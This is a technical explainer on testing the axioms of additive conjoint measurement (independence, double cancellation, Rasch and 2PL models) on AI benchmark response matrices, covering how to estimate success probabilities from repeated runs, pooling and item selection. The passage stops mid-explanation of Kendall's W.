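# Testing the axioms of additive conjoint measurement on AI benchmark results

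## Additive conjoint measurement and what its axioms say about benchmark results

Additive conjoint measurement is a theory from mathematical psychology about outcomes that depend on two factors. It gives the conditions under which ranking the outcomes is enough to put both factors on numerical scales with equal units. The economist Gérard Debreu arrived at a version of the theory in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently published theirs in 1964. Psychologists wanted such a theory because they cannot add two abilities by laying them end to end, as they could with two rods. AI researchers have much the same problem, because they infer a model's abilities from its answers to test items and would like to measure those abilities in equal units.

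### The response matrix and the ten-point gain

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, such as exam questions or coding tasks, used to test AI models. A program or a judge marks each model's answers, and the results go into a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a table to look for faulty questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On many benchmarks, a model's score is the sum of its row, usually given as a percentage.

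Researchers must decide what each row represents. In its textbook on AI measurement, the Stanford AIMS Lab gives each language model its own row on knowledge tests. On agent tests, each row is a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles search, tools and error recovery, because the scaffold contributes substantially to the score.

If one model climbs from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another climbs from 85% to 95%, both gain the same number of correct answers. But as the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes, people seldom care about the benchmark score for its own sake. They care about capability, and equal gains in score need not be equal gains in capability.

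On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any relabelling that keeps the order preserves all of it. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the attribute. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the ranking of models on a leaderboard as ordinal.

The difference matters when scores are averaged. Luce and Suppes (2002), in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare a set P with the values 1, 4 and 5 and a set Q with the values 2, 3 and 6. Q has the higher mean, 11/3 against 10/3. Relabeling the values without changing their order can turn P into 1, 5 and 6 and Q into 2, 2.1 and 6.1. P then has the higher mean, 4 against 3.4. If only the order of benchmark scores is meaningful, comparisons of averages across several benchmarks can reverse in the same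 way.

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that nearly all current evaluations report simple aggregates such as average accuracy, and that the average treats every question as equally informative about capability. That assumption may be harmless, but conjoint measurement offers a way to examine something close to it.

### Equal units from order alone

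Physicists build many of their scales by combining objects. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) gives the example of two lumps of clay, which weigh as much pressed together as the sum of their separate weights. A physicist can therefore measure weight by counting copies of a unit. Abilities do not combine in this way, and in 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychological attributes therefore could not be measurable quantities. Luce and Tukey's paper in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* later proved that an attribute can be measurable even when objects cannot be combined in this way.

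Additive conjoint measurement needs two factors that jointly produce an outcome. For example, mass is volume times density, so the logarithm of mass is the sum of the logarithms of volume and density. Comparing different volumes of various substances on a pan balance gives only the order of their masses. With enough volumes and substances, that order fixes both logarithms, up to a choice of unit and zero points.

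On a benchmark, the two factors are the model and the item, and the outcome is the cell probability, the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. Single results of 0 or 1 provide very little ordering information, so researchers have to estimate these probabilities from repeated trials or from a group of models. Cell probabilities do not add as they stand, because a stronger model cannot gain 0.2 on an item where the weaker one already succeeds with probability 0.9. They may still add after a monotone rescaling, which stretches the probability scale without changing which of two cells is higher. Perline and colleagues describe this in terms of analysis of variance, the standard way to split a table into row effects and column effects, and ask whether a monotone rescaling can remove the interaction.

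A hypothetical example shows where the unit comes from. If Model A answers an easy item correctly 40% of the time and Model B answers a hard item correctly 40% of the time, B's lead over A exactly offsets the difference in difficulty between the two items. If Model B scores 65% on the easy item and Model C scores 65% on the hard one, C's lead over B offsets the same difference, so the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. We can establish this without subtracting one percentage from another. Models spaced equally in this way form a standard sequence, and counting its steps measures ability in the same way that counting unit weights measures the weight of a piece of clay.

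The axioms are meant to rule out gaps that are equal with this pair of items but unequal with another.

### The axioms for models, items and cell probabilities

Write p(i, j) for the cell probability of model i on item j.

Weak order requires that any two cells can be compared and that the comparisons are transitive, so if one cell is at least as high as a second, and the second is at least as high as a third, then the first is at least as high as the third. Probabilities satisfy this automatically because they are numbers. The empirical claim is the prior assumption that each model has one stable probability of success on each item under fixed test conditions.

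Independence, also called single cancellation, is the axiom that models keep the same order on every item and items keep the same order for every model. For all models i and k and all items j and l:

p(i, j) ≥ p(k, j) if and only if p(i, l) ≥ p(k, l)

p(i, j) ≥ p(i, l) if and only if p(k, j) ≥ p(k, l)

If we plot one curve per model, with the items along the horizontal axis, the condition on models means that the curves never cross. This is not enough for additivity because, as Luce and Suppes remark, some families of non-crossing curves cannot be turned into parallel straight lines by stretching the axes.

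Double cancellation supplies part of what is missing. It concerns three models A, B and C and three items 1, 2 and 3, that is, a 3×3 block of cells:

if p(A, 2) ≥ p(B, 1) and p(B, 3) ≥ p(C, 2), then p(A, 3) ≥ p(C, 1)

The condition can be read as a statement about trade-offs between models and items. Suppose the models run from weak (A) to strong (C) and the items from hard (1) to easy (3). If p(A, 2) ≥ p(B, 1), then moving from item 1 to item 2 helps at least as much as moving from Model A to Model B. If p(B, 3) ≥ p(C, 2), then moving from item 2 to item 3 helps at least as much as moving from Model B to Model C. Together, these imply that moving from item 1 to item 3 should help at least as much as moving from Model A to Model C. The invented table below violates this condition.

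| | Item 1 (hard) | Item 2 | Item 3 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so independence holds. Both premises of double cancellation also hold, since 0.40 exceeds 0.35 and 0.80 exceeds 0.75. But its conclusion fails, because Model A's probability on item 3 is 0.60, below Model C's 0.65 on item 1. This violation, which a leaderboard would not show, means that no assignment of numbers to the models and items can make the table additive, even after an order-preserving rescaling of the probabilities.

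Luce and Suppes state the condition with equalities instead of inequalities, a form called the Thomsen condition. They add that with three or more factors, a suitably generalised form of independence makes it possible to derive the Thomsen condition rather than assume it. A benchmark run that crossed models and items with several prompting methods, for example, would have a third factor.

Solvability is the axiom that some change in one factor can exactly offset any change in the other. Given models i and k and an item j, there must be an item l with p(k, l) = p(i, j), and the same must hold with models and items swapped. The standard sequence above relied on this at every step, because each new model had to score exactly 40% or 65%. Later authors weakened the axiom to restricted solvability, which requires an exact match only where the available items give values both above and below the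 target.

The Archimedean condition excludes differences that are infinitely large compared with others. It requires that a standard sequence, which moves in equal steps, end after finitely many steps if it stays between two given models, however small the steps are. Without this condition, two models could be so far apart that no finite number of equal steps would lead from one to the other, and no real number could express the gap.

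### The representation theorem, and which axioms it needs

Together these conditions imply the representation theorem, provided that both factors make some difference to the outcome. There exist a number φ(i) for every model and a number ψ(j) for every item such that

p(i, j) ≥ p(k, l) if and only if φ(i) + ψ(j) ≥ φ(k) + ψ(l)

The interval scale depends on the theorem's uniqueness claim. If another pair of functions φ′ and ψ′ represents the same order by addition, then φ′ = rφ + s and ψ′ = rψ + t, with the same positive r in both. Only the unit and the two zero points can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. So if the gap between Models A and B is twice the gap between Models C and D on one additive representation, it is twice as large on all of them.

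Luce and Suppes note that exponentiating the two scales of an additive representation gives a multiplicative representation of the same order, in which equal differences become equal ratios. Both representations fit the data equally well.

Weak order, independence and double cancellation are necessary for additivity. Any additive table satisfies them, so one real violation, as opposed to a fluke of sampling, rules out an additive representation. The Archimedean condition is also necessary, because the real numbers have the same property. Solvability is a structural assumption about how rich the set of models and items is, and an additive table can fail it. For example, if a table has two models whose abilities differ by 1 and two items whose difficulties differ by 3, it is additive by construction, but swapping the items cannot offset swapping the models.

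Benchmark results cover a finite number of items and models, so exact solvability will nearly always fail. The Archimedean condition holds trivially because a finite table contains no infinite sequences. Luce and Tukey's original list of axioms did not include independence, since full solvability and double cancellation together imply it. Without solvability, that derivation no longer works, so independence and double cancellation need to be checked separately.

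Perline and colleagues also warn that a finite table can satisfy those two axioms and still have no additive representation, and they refer to work by Dana Scott (1964) and Amos Tversky (1967) for conditions that are necessary and sufficient. The missing conditions are the higher-order cancellation axioms. They apply to any list of inequalities between cells in which each model appears as often on the left as on the right, and each item does too. In an additive table, the left sides and the right sides of such a list have the same total, so the inequalities cannot all hold if even one of them is strict. Double cancellation is the case with three inequalities, and longer lists give the higher orders. A finite table is additive if every such list meets this condition.

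Even then, the uniqueness claim does not carry over unchanged. Suppose a strong model scores 0.9 on an easy item and 0.6 on a hard one, while a weak model scores 0.7 and 0.3 (these scores are invented). If the weak model and the hard item are both assigned 0, the order of the four cells requires only that the easy item's value exceed the strong model's and that both be positive. Values of 2 for the easy item and 1 for the strong model work, but so do 100 and 1. Adding models and items narrows the range of values that work, but in most finite tables some range remains. Luce and Suppes say that the set of all numerical representations of a finite difference structure, a close relative of these tables, generally has no simple mathematical description. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when finite sets do fix an additive representation up to a change of unit and zero. A benchmark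 that passed every cancellation test would therefore support intervals only within bounds, whose tightness depends on the number and spread of models and items.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed his model of test responses in 1960, without reference to conjoint measurement. It belongs to item response theory, the family of statistical models that relate the probability of a correct answer to the ability of the test taker and the properties of the item. In the Rasch model the log-odds of success equal model ability minus item difficulty:

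ln[p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j))] = θ(i) − δ(j)

The logarithm of the odds rises whenever p rises, so comparing two cell probabilities is the same as comparing two differences θ − δ. Three lines then suffice for the axioms:

1. p(i, j) ≥ p(k, j) means θ(i) − δ(j) ≥ θ(k) − δ(j), which reduces to θ(i) ≥ θ(k) whatever the item; the same step with a fixed model orders the items.
2. p(A, 2) ≥ p(B, 1) and p(B, 3) ≥ p(C, 2) mean θ(A) − δ(2) ≥ θ(B) − δ(1) and θ(B) − δ(3) ≥ θ(C) − δ(2).
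3. Adding these and cancelling θ(B) and δ(2) leaves θ(A) − δ(3) ≥ θ(C) − δ(1), which is p(A, 3) ≥ p(C, 1).

Higher-order cancellation follows by adding longer lists in the same way.

If the Rasch model held on a benchmark, ten-point gains at different accuracy levels could be compared in terms of ability, θ. On a single item, going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by about 0.41, and going from 85% to 95% raises them by about 1.21, so the second gain in ability would be about three times as large. A whole benchmark mixes items of different difficulty, so its conversion from percentages to ability would depend on the mix, but equal steps in accuracy would still not be equal steps in θ.

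The three lines do not depend on the logistic curve. Perline and colleagues mention that the inverse of the normal distribution works equally well as the rescaling, and any rule by which p increases with θ − δ satisfies the cancellation axioms. A table that passes is therefore compatible with the Rasch model, but also with other models. The logistic form adds the statistical property that the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers. The *Conclusion* to the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook lists this property among those that justify using sum scores as measurements, and describes more elaborate models as trading such properties for flexibility.

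The commonest of these is the two-parameter model (2PL), which gives each item its own slope a(j), called discrimination:

ln[p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j))] = a(j) × (θ(i) − δ(j)), with a(j) > 0

Models still rank in the same order on every item, since all slopes are positive, but the difficulty order of the items can change from one model to another. In an invented example, item X has slope 2 and difficulty 0, and item Y has slope 0.5 and difficulty −1. A model of ability −1 answers X correctly 12% of the time and Y 50% of the time, so X is harder for it. A model of ability 2 gets 98% on X and 82% on Y, so Y is harder for it. Independence fails because the item curves cross, which makes the order of the items depend on the model's ability.

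Davison, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, report Brogden's (1977) general result that response probabilities satisfy the axioms if they follow the Rasch model, but not if they follow the two-parameter model. In a finite table, however, the order of the cells may still be additive under the two-parameter model if the slopes are nearly equal, or if the curves cross at abilities that no AI model in the table has.

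Guessing gives four-option multiple-choice items an accuracy floor of about 25%. This doesn't change the order of the cells if all items have the same floor. But if a benchmark mixes multiple-choice items with open questions, the floors differ, and a weak model may score higher on a hard multiple-choice item than on a moderately difficult open question, while a strong model does the reverse.

### What exists for AI data

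As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested double cancellation, or the axioms as a set, on AI benchmark results. Such tests on human responses date back to at least 1979, when Perline and colleagues ran theirs. According to Davison and colleagues, direct tests of this kind have not led to clear conclusions.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* comes closest in intent, though it contains no test. It proposes that AI researchers start from axioms about observable comparisons and let the strength of the axioms that hold determine the type of scale. Conjoint measurement is part of this approach.

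*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) checks scale type in a different way. Its test items are sequences to continue, rated by how hard they are for a reference language model to describe, and it derives ability scores for twelve examinees from those ratings. If the scores form a ratio scale, scores based on different reference models should be proportional, as kelvin and rankine are, with no offset like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is a sensible check, but it compares finished scales, whereas double cancellation examines the cells before a scale is built. The study leaves for future work whether ability and the logarithm of computing effort combine additively.

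AI researchers have mostly fitted item response models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks and used them to choose the most informative items for each language model under test. Fitting a separate one-dimensional model to each benchmark worked better than fitting a single one to all six, and better than using multidimensional models. With only ten items per benchmark, the method reduced the average error in predicting a language model's rank on a related benchmark from 20.0 places to 10.1.

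But predicted ranks depend only on the order of the ability estimates, so any increasing transformation of the estimates would leave the ranks unchanged. Predicting ranks accurately is therefore not evidence that the estimates have equal units. Another measure in the study, the step-to-step variation of scores during training, adds up differences between scores, which assumes that the units are equal.

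*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a four-parameter model, with a slope, difficulty, floor and ceiling for each item, to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It assumed that a single ability underlies the answers and that success rises with it, which it treated as a standard assumption that generally holds for language models. Its method predicted individual answers with 80.0% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for a rival method built on a one-parameter formula. The rival also uses a neural network to learn interactions between items and ability, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the Rasch model and its competitors. Still, the similar results suggest that predictive accuracy does not distinguish well between additive and non-additive structure.

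Other papers assume additivity from the start. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement theory to language model evaluation, including the comparison of raters. It uses an additive model because such models mathematically guarantee invariant comparisons, though the guarantee holds only if the additive model is true of the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study more than 4,000 language models from a public leaderboard using factor analysis and generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores among its sources. Variance is calculated from differences between scores, so this approach also assumes the quantitative structure that an axiom test would check.

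The sharpest contrast is with *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that the sum score contains all the information about ability. It derives the Rasch model from that assumption and concludes that any two sound items should correlate positively across models. It flags items that break this pattern as likely to have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. This is a reasonable way to find bad questions, but in a test of the axioms the same items would count as possible evidence against additivity. A researcher who removed every item that misfits the Rasch model before testing cancellation would have largely guaranteed that the remaining items satisfied it.

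## Building a matrix of success probabilities from benchmark runs

The axioms compare cell probabilities, but a typical benchmark run gives only one right-or-wrong result per cell. The invented response matrix below shows why one result per cell is not enough.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table is perfectly ordered, since no mark falls from left to right or from top to bottom. But it violates independence if we take equal marks to mean equal probabilities. Models A and B would then be equal on item 1, so independence would require them to be equal on item 2 as well, yet A failed that item and B solved it. This reading of the marks is mistaken, because one failure each on a hard item does not show that A and B are equally likely to fail it.

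The alternative is to treat ties as undecided, so that only a 1 against a 0 counts as a difference. Independence then holds, but there is almost nothing left to test. If Model A has an ability of 1, Models B and C have an ability of 2, and the items have difficulties of 2, 1 and 0, then ability exceeds difficulty in every cell containing a 1 and in no cell containing a 0. All the observed differences therefore agree with an additive table, so no cancellation axiom of any order can fail. Such abilities and difficulties exist for every perfectly ordered table of 0s and 1s, whatever probabilities produced it.

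With only one mark per model on each item, two models can also rank in opposite orders on two items by chance. Suppose a stronger model solves each item with probability 0.7 and a weaker model solves each with probability 0.5. In one run, there is a 10.5% chance that only the stronger model solves one item and only the weaker model solves the other. A matrix of 134 models and 500 items contains more than a billion combinations of two models and two items, so many of them will show this reversal even if independence is true.

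Researchers therefore need a proportion in each cell, based on several trials. They can run one model many times on one item, pool models with the same total score, or pool items they assigned to the same class in advance. Each method rests on a different assumption about what counts as a repetition.

### Running one model many times on one item

The most direct way to estimate a model's probability of success on an item is to run the item many times. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the probability of success is the same in each. Perline and colleagues dismissed this method as clearly impossible for human test takers, since their answers on repeated occasions would not be independent. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that language models can produce independent answers to the same question, whereas humans cannot completely forget their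 previous thoughts. Answering a question does not normally change a model's weights, and an evaluator can start every run with an empty context.

Independence can still fail if an agent leaves files behind for the next run, if a chat product stores memories, or if a server returns a cached answer to a repeated prompt. The probability of success can also change over time. *Data*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's measurement textbook, cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on certain tasks fell from 84% to 51% within three months. It is safer to use a dated version of each model and to mix the order of the runs so that any drift is spread across rows and columns.

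Answers vary between runs mainly because language models generate text by sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. Lowering the temperature setting makes the most probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and at zero the software always takes the top one. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that variation between repeated answers was larger than variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8, but smaller at 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

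*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) treats temperature as a scaling factor on the log-odds of success. This is exact for a one-token answer with a single wrong alternative, but not in general. Where it is exact, temperature doesn't matter for the axioms, because rescaling the log-odds leaves the order of the cells unchanged. With more wrong alternatives, temperature can change that order. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks the right option on a four-option question 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, and picks the right option on a two-option question 45% of the time. At temperature 0.2, each option's probability is raised to the fifth power and rescaled so that they sum to one. The success rates become 91% on the first question and 27% on the second, which reverses their order. The temperature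 therefore has to stay the same across a row. Two rows may use different temperatures, but each row then represents a model at its own setting.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that this hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, because the model always picks the most probable token, even when another is almost as probable. It also does not make results fully repeatable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs under fully deterministic token selection, and Messing cites a study in which computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. A matrix built from temperature-zero runs would consist largely of 0s and 1s, which brings back the problem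 of ties.

The evaluator can either fix one prompt wording or average over several. Averaging is often sensible for an ordinary benchmark score. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. But a wording that helps on one item and hurts on another can change both cells of the matrix without changing the average score.

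Averaging can also create new violations. In the invented example below, the wording has no effect on Model A's results but a large effect on Model B's.

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, either prompt | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Model B, first prompt | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Model B, second prompt | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Model B, average of both | 0.63 | 0.37 |

These values follow the Rasch model exactly under each prompt. Model B is better on both items with the first prompt, and Model A is better on both with the second. But if we average the values over the two prompts, A is better on the easy item and B on the hard one, so independence fails. It is therefore better to test the axioms with one wording and then repeat the whole test with another. Each wording also needs several runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in correctness into item difficulty,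 prompt sensitivity and variation between runs. With only one run per item and wording, it could not separate the last two, so it treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

Grader error is harmless in one case. Suppose a grader passes a wrong answer with probability f and fails a right answer with probability m, whatever the model or item. The observed pass rate is then

f + (1 − f − m) × p

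which rises with the true probability p as long as f + m is below 1. The order of the cells survives. It may not survive if the error rates differ between cells, for example if a grader is lenient on one item or prefers one developer's style.

When another language model does the grading, scores can depend on which model is the judge. Messing analysed 141 responses to safety prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, graded by three judge models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements specific to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. More runs of the same model with the same judge would not remove either source of variance. For the axiom tests, items with an answer key or an automatic check are easier to defend. If a judge is unavoidable, a separate matrix should be built for each judge, for the same reason as with prompts.

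### Pooling models with the same total score

When each model has answered each item only once, researchers can put models with the same total score into one score group and use the proportion of the group that solved an item as the value of that cell in the matrix. This assumes that the members of a group have the same ability. Psychologists test human data this way. For example, Perline and colleagues sorted 490 released prisoners by their total on nine yes-or-no items about their records and circumstances, which gave nine groups of between 8 and 86 people.

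The trouble is that the total score holds all the information about ability (in statistical terms, is sufficient) only under the Rasch model. We can see this from the models that solve exactly one of two items, X and Y. Under the Rasch model, the odds that the solved item was X are

exp[θ − δ(X)] / exp[θ − δ(Y)] = exp[δ(Y) − δ(X)]

Ability has cancelled out, so once we know a model's total, we learn nothing more about its ability from which item it solved. Under the two-parameter model, ability does not cancel. For the two items in the earlier example, X has slope 2 and difficulty 0, and Y has slope 0.5 and difficulty −1. If a model of ability θ solved only one of them, the odds that it was X are exp(1.5θ − 0.5). Among models with one point, those of ability −1 earned it on X 12% of the time, and those of ability 2 did so 92% of the time. Putting them all in one group ignores evidence that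 their abilities differ.

Grouping by total score therefore assumes part of what the test is meant to check. Perline and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping relies on statistical theory and not on conjoint measurement. It also favours the Rasch model over other additive models, such as the normal-curve model, for which the total score is not a sufficient statistic. If a table built this way failed the test, the grouping might be the cause.

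Grouping people by total score also guarantees some agreement with independence, whatever their responses, because the proportions in a group's row must add up to the group's score. In the prisoner data, the 15 people with a score of 1 had proportions of 0.27 and 0.73 on two items and zero on the other seven, which add up to 1. A higher-scoring group must therefore have a higher row sum than a lower-scoring one, so it cannot do worse on every item.

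Benchmark runs also include too few systems to group by total score. Domingue's *ConjointChecks* (2024), an R package that tests the cancellation axioms, by default keeps only total scores shared by at least ten respondents. Its worked example simulates 2,000 respondents and 20 items, or about 95 respondents for each of the 21 possible totals. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists a matrix of 134 systems and 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues. That matrix has 501 possible totals, and its systems could form at most 13 groups of ten. Even 13 groups would require the systems to cluster on a few exact scores, and there is no reason to expect that they do.

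Even with thousands of models, few share each possible total score, because AI benchmarks have so many items. Qu and colleagues used results for 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Its smallest benchmark has 541 items, which leaves about four models per possible total. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items, so there are more than five possible totals for every model.

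Wider groups would each contain enough models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) plots success on individual MMLU items after sorting models into six equal-sized bins by their scores on all the other items. Leaving the plotted item out of the score avoids counting it twice. But each bin mixes models of visibly different ability, and averaging over them can change the shape of the table, just as averaging over prompts did.

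Ten models in a group are also not equivalent to ten independent trials. Wang notes that current language models train on similar data with similar methods, and that models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions. Ten variants of one base model may fail an item for the same reason, which would make the proportion look more precise than it is. Score groups are a poor choice for AI data when repeated runs are affordable. They are mainly useful for comparison with human studies, or for old models that nobody can run any more.

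### Pooling items fixed in advance

Items can serve as the repetitions instead. If a class contains 40 items, one run of each gives a proportion out of 40 for every model, and the class takes the place of a single item in the matrix. The rows are still individual models, so we don't need to find models of equal ability. Georg Rasch did something similar when he pooled 16 items into seven groups to smooth the test results of 1,094 Danish military recruits. Perline and colleagues later tested the pooled table.

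This method assumes that the items in a class are interchangeable. If they differ in difficulty, pooling them can break additivity even when the Rasch model holds for every item. Suppose one class contains an item of difficulty −3 and an item of difficulty 3, while another contains two items of difficulty 0. A model of ability −2 averages 37% on the mixed class and 12% on the uniform one. A model of ability 2 averages 63% and 88%. The mixed class is easier for the weak model and harder for the strong one, so independence fails. Mixing difficulties is less of a problem if they are spread in the same way within each class, but checking this requires item-level data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

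Subject labels and question templates are not reliable guides either. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 1,000 deduction puzzles of the form "Sheep are afraid of mice. Jessica is a sheep. What is Jessica afraid of?" Based on language models' results, the puzzles fell into three clusters, which largely matched the animal in the correct answer. Whether a model solved a puzzle seems to have depended partly on which animal it tended to name, even though the puzzles look interchangeable. MMLU-Pro items from the same subject also seemed to require substantially different kinds of reasoning.

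The researcher must also choose the classes before the test. If items are sorted by the results of the models under test, the classes will fit those results, partly by fitting their noise. Generated items, such as arithmetic problems with the same number of digits and carries, are the best candidates for pooling because the researcher can specify their difficulty without looking at any answers. Even then, a few repeated runs on individual items would help check that the class is as uniform as it looks.

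### Choosing rows and columns

A row should stand for everything that affects the probability of success apart from the item. On agent benchmarks, each row should therefore be a model together with its scaffold. The Stanford AIMS Lab reports that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has results for 128 combinations of 31 scaffolds and 42 models. It suggests averaging over scaffolds to measure model ability, and treating each combination as its own test taker to measure system ability. The second option is better for testing the axioms, because averaging over scaffolds carries the same risk as averaging over prompts. Any resulting scale then measures systems, and separating the contributions of model and scaffold requires a design that crosses the two.

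Ordinary question answering needs the same care. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that LLaMA 65B has reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that presents the items and marks the answers. If rows came from different harnesses, a violation might be due entirely to the harnesses rather than the models. The provider, model version, reasoning setting and any limit on tool use are also part of a row's definition.

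Columns should be items that at least some of the models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. Wang finds that a model's success rates on individual questions closely fit a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. For a model with an average of 50%, this implies success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 on about 41% of the items. With a modest number of runs, many of those cells will have observed rates of exactly 0 or 1, which produces ties again. The number of runs needed depends on how close the cells' success probabilities are to each other.

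Terminal-Bench reports results on a scale from 0 to 100, and an average of partial credit is not a probability of success. The order of these averages can change if the benchmark's designers award points differently. Setting a pass mark in advance avoids this problem, because each run then counts as either a success or a failure.

Gaps in a matrix are rarely random. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled because evaluators ran older models on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. Filling the gaps with predictions from an item response model would be a mistake, because the predicted cells would satisfy that model's assumptions. It is better to restrict the test to problems that every model attempted.

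### Where to find item-level results

Several public collections contain results for individual items. The Stanford AIMS Lab's torch_measure covers 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full response matrices. OpenEval, the repository that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. It also records the test conditions for each response. Every Eval Ever is larger, with 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but item-level files are optional and the collection consists mainly of aggregate scores. It has fields for the temperature and the number of samples, although contributors can leave them empty if they do not know them.

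Most of this material records one attempt per model and item, which limits its use for testing the axioms. However, the CRUXEval matrix in torch_measure gives success rates over ten samples for 38 models and 800 items, and Wang's analysis used about 1,000 answers per model and question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified, Wang's analysis had to rely on single answers from the leaderboard. Repeating a software task that takes an agent an hour costs much more than repeating a short mathematics problem, so the first tests of the axioms will probably use short questions. Public data can still help researchers choose models and items before they pay for their own runs.

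### Fixing the items and their order on separate data

Testing independence involves ordering the models and items, and chance differences can look like an order. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two items. In ten runs per item, it will solve one more often than the other about 82% of the time, making that item seem easier. If the researcher orders the items by these runs and then checks the order on the same runs, this model's results will automatically agree with it. Using all the models to set the order weakens the effect but does not remove it.

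Selecting items causes a similar bias. Removing items that fit badly makes the data more likely to pass the axiom tests, as with the filtering of faulty questions described earlier. If researchers search for 3×3 blocks that seem to violate an axiom and report those, a failure becomes more likely, because extreme results are partly due to chance.

Because AI models can be run again, a researcher can use a pilot set of runs to drop items that every model solves or fails, order the models and items, and choose the blocks. The researcher then records these choices and tests the axioms only on new runs. Items with a wrong answer key should also be removed at the pilot stage, but only after someone has checked the question, since a poor fit doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

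Archived single answers allow only a weaker separation between the data used for ordering and the data used for testing. An analyst can use one set of models to order the items and another to test them, provided that no model in one set is closely related to a model in the other. With score groups, the analyst can use half of the items to sort the models and the other half to fill the cells. The rows then no longer have to add up to the total used for grouping, although the models within a group may still differ in ability.

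## Checking that models and items keep the same order

Independence comes first because it is the easiest axiom to check. Two models and two items are enough to reveal a violation. Checking it also involves sorting the rows and columns, which the double cancellation test requires too.

Either half of the axiom can fail while the other holds. Model order requires that no item reverse the order of two models, and item order requires that no model reverse the order of two items. People who compare benchmark scores mostly care about model order, but an additive scale needs both because it measures the gap between two models by the difference in item difficulty that offsets it.

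### Two items whose curves cross

The two-parameter model, which gives each item its own slope, can order items differently for different AI models, but it keeps the AI models in the same order on every item. In an invented example, item 1 has slope 1 and difficulty 0, and item 2 has slope 3 and difficulty 0.5.

| Model's ability | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
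| 1 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Both columns rise with ability, so the models keep the same order on both items. But item 1 is easier for the two weaker models and item 2 is easier for the two stronger ones. The curves cross at an ability of 0.75, where θ = 3(θ − 0.5). A model of that ability answers either item correctly 68% of the time.

The curves of items with different slopes always cross, but a matrix shows the violation only if it contains models on both sides of the crossing. If every model in the example had an ability above 0.75, item 2 would be easier for all of them and item order would appear to hold. A matrix of only the strongest current models is therefore a weak test of item order.

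### Sorting the matrix and computing Kendall's W

The researcher first sorts the rows and columns by average success rate, from lowest to highest, preferably using the pilot runs. If independence holds, a model that is ahead on every item also has the higher average, so sorting by averages finds the right order. The cell probabilities should then never fall from left to right or from top to bottom. Any fall is a reversal, and the researcher can list reversals separately for models and items.

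Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, summarises how well several rankings of the same objects agree. For model order, each item ranks the models. For item order, each model ranks the items. With m rankings of n objects, we add up the ranks that each object received and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then, if there are no ties,

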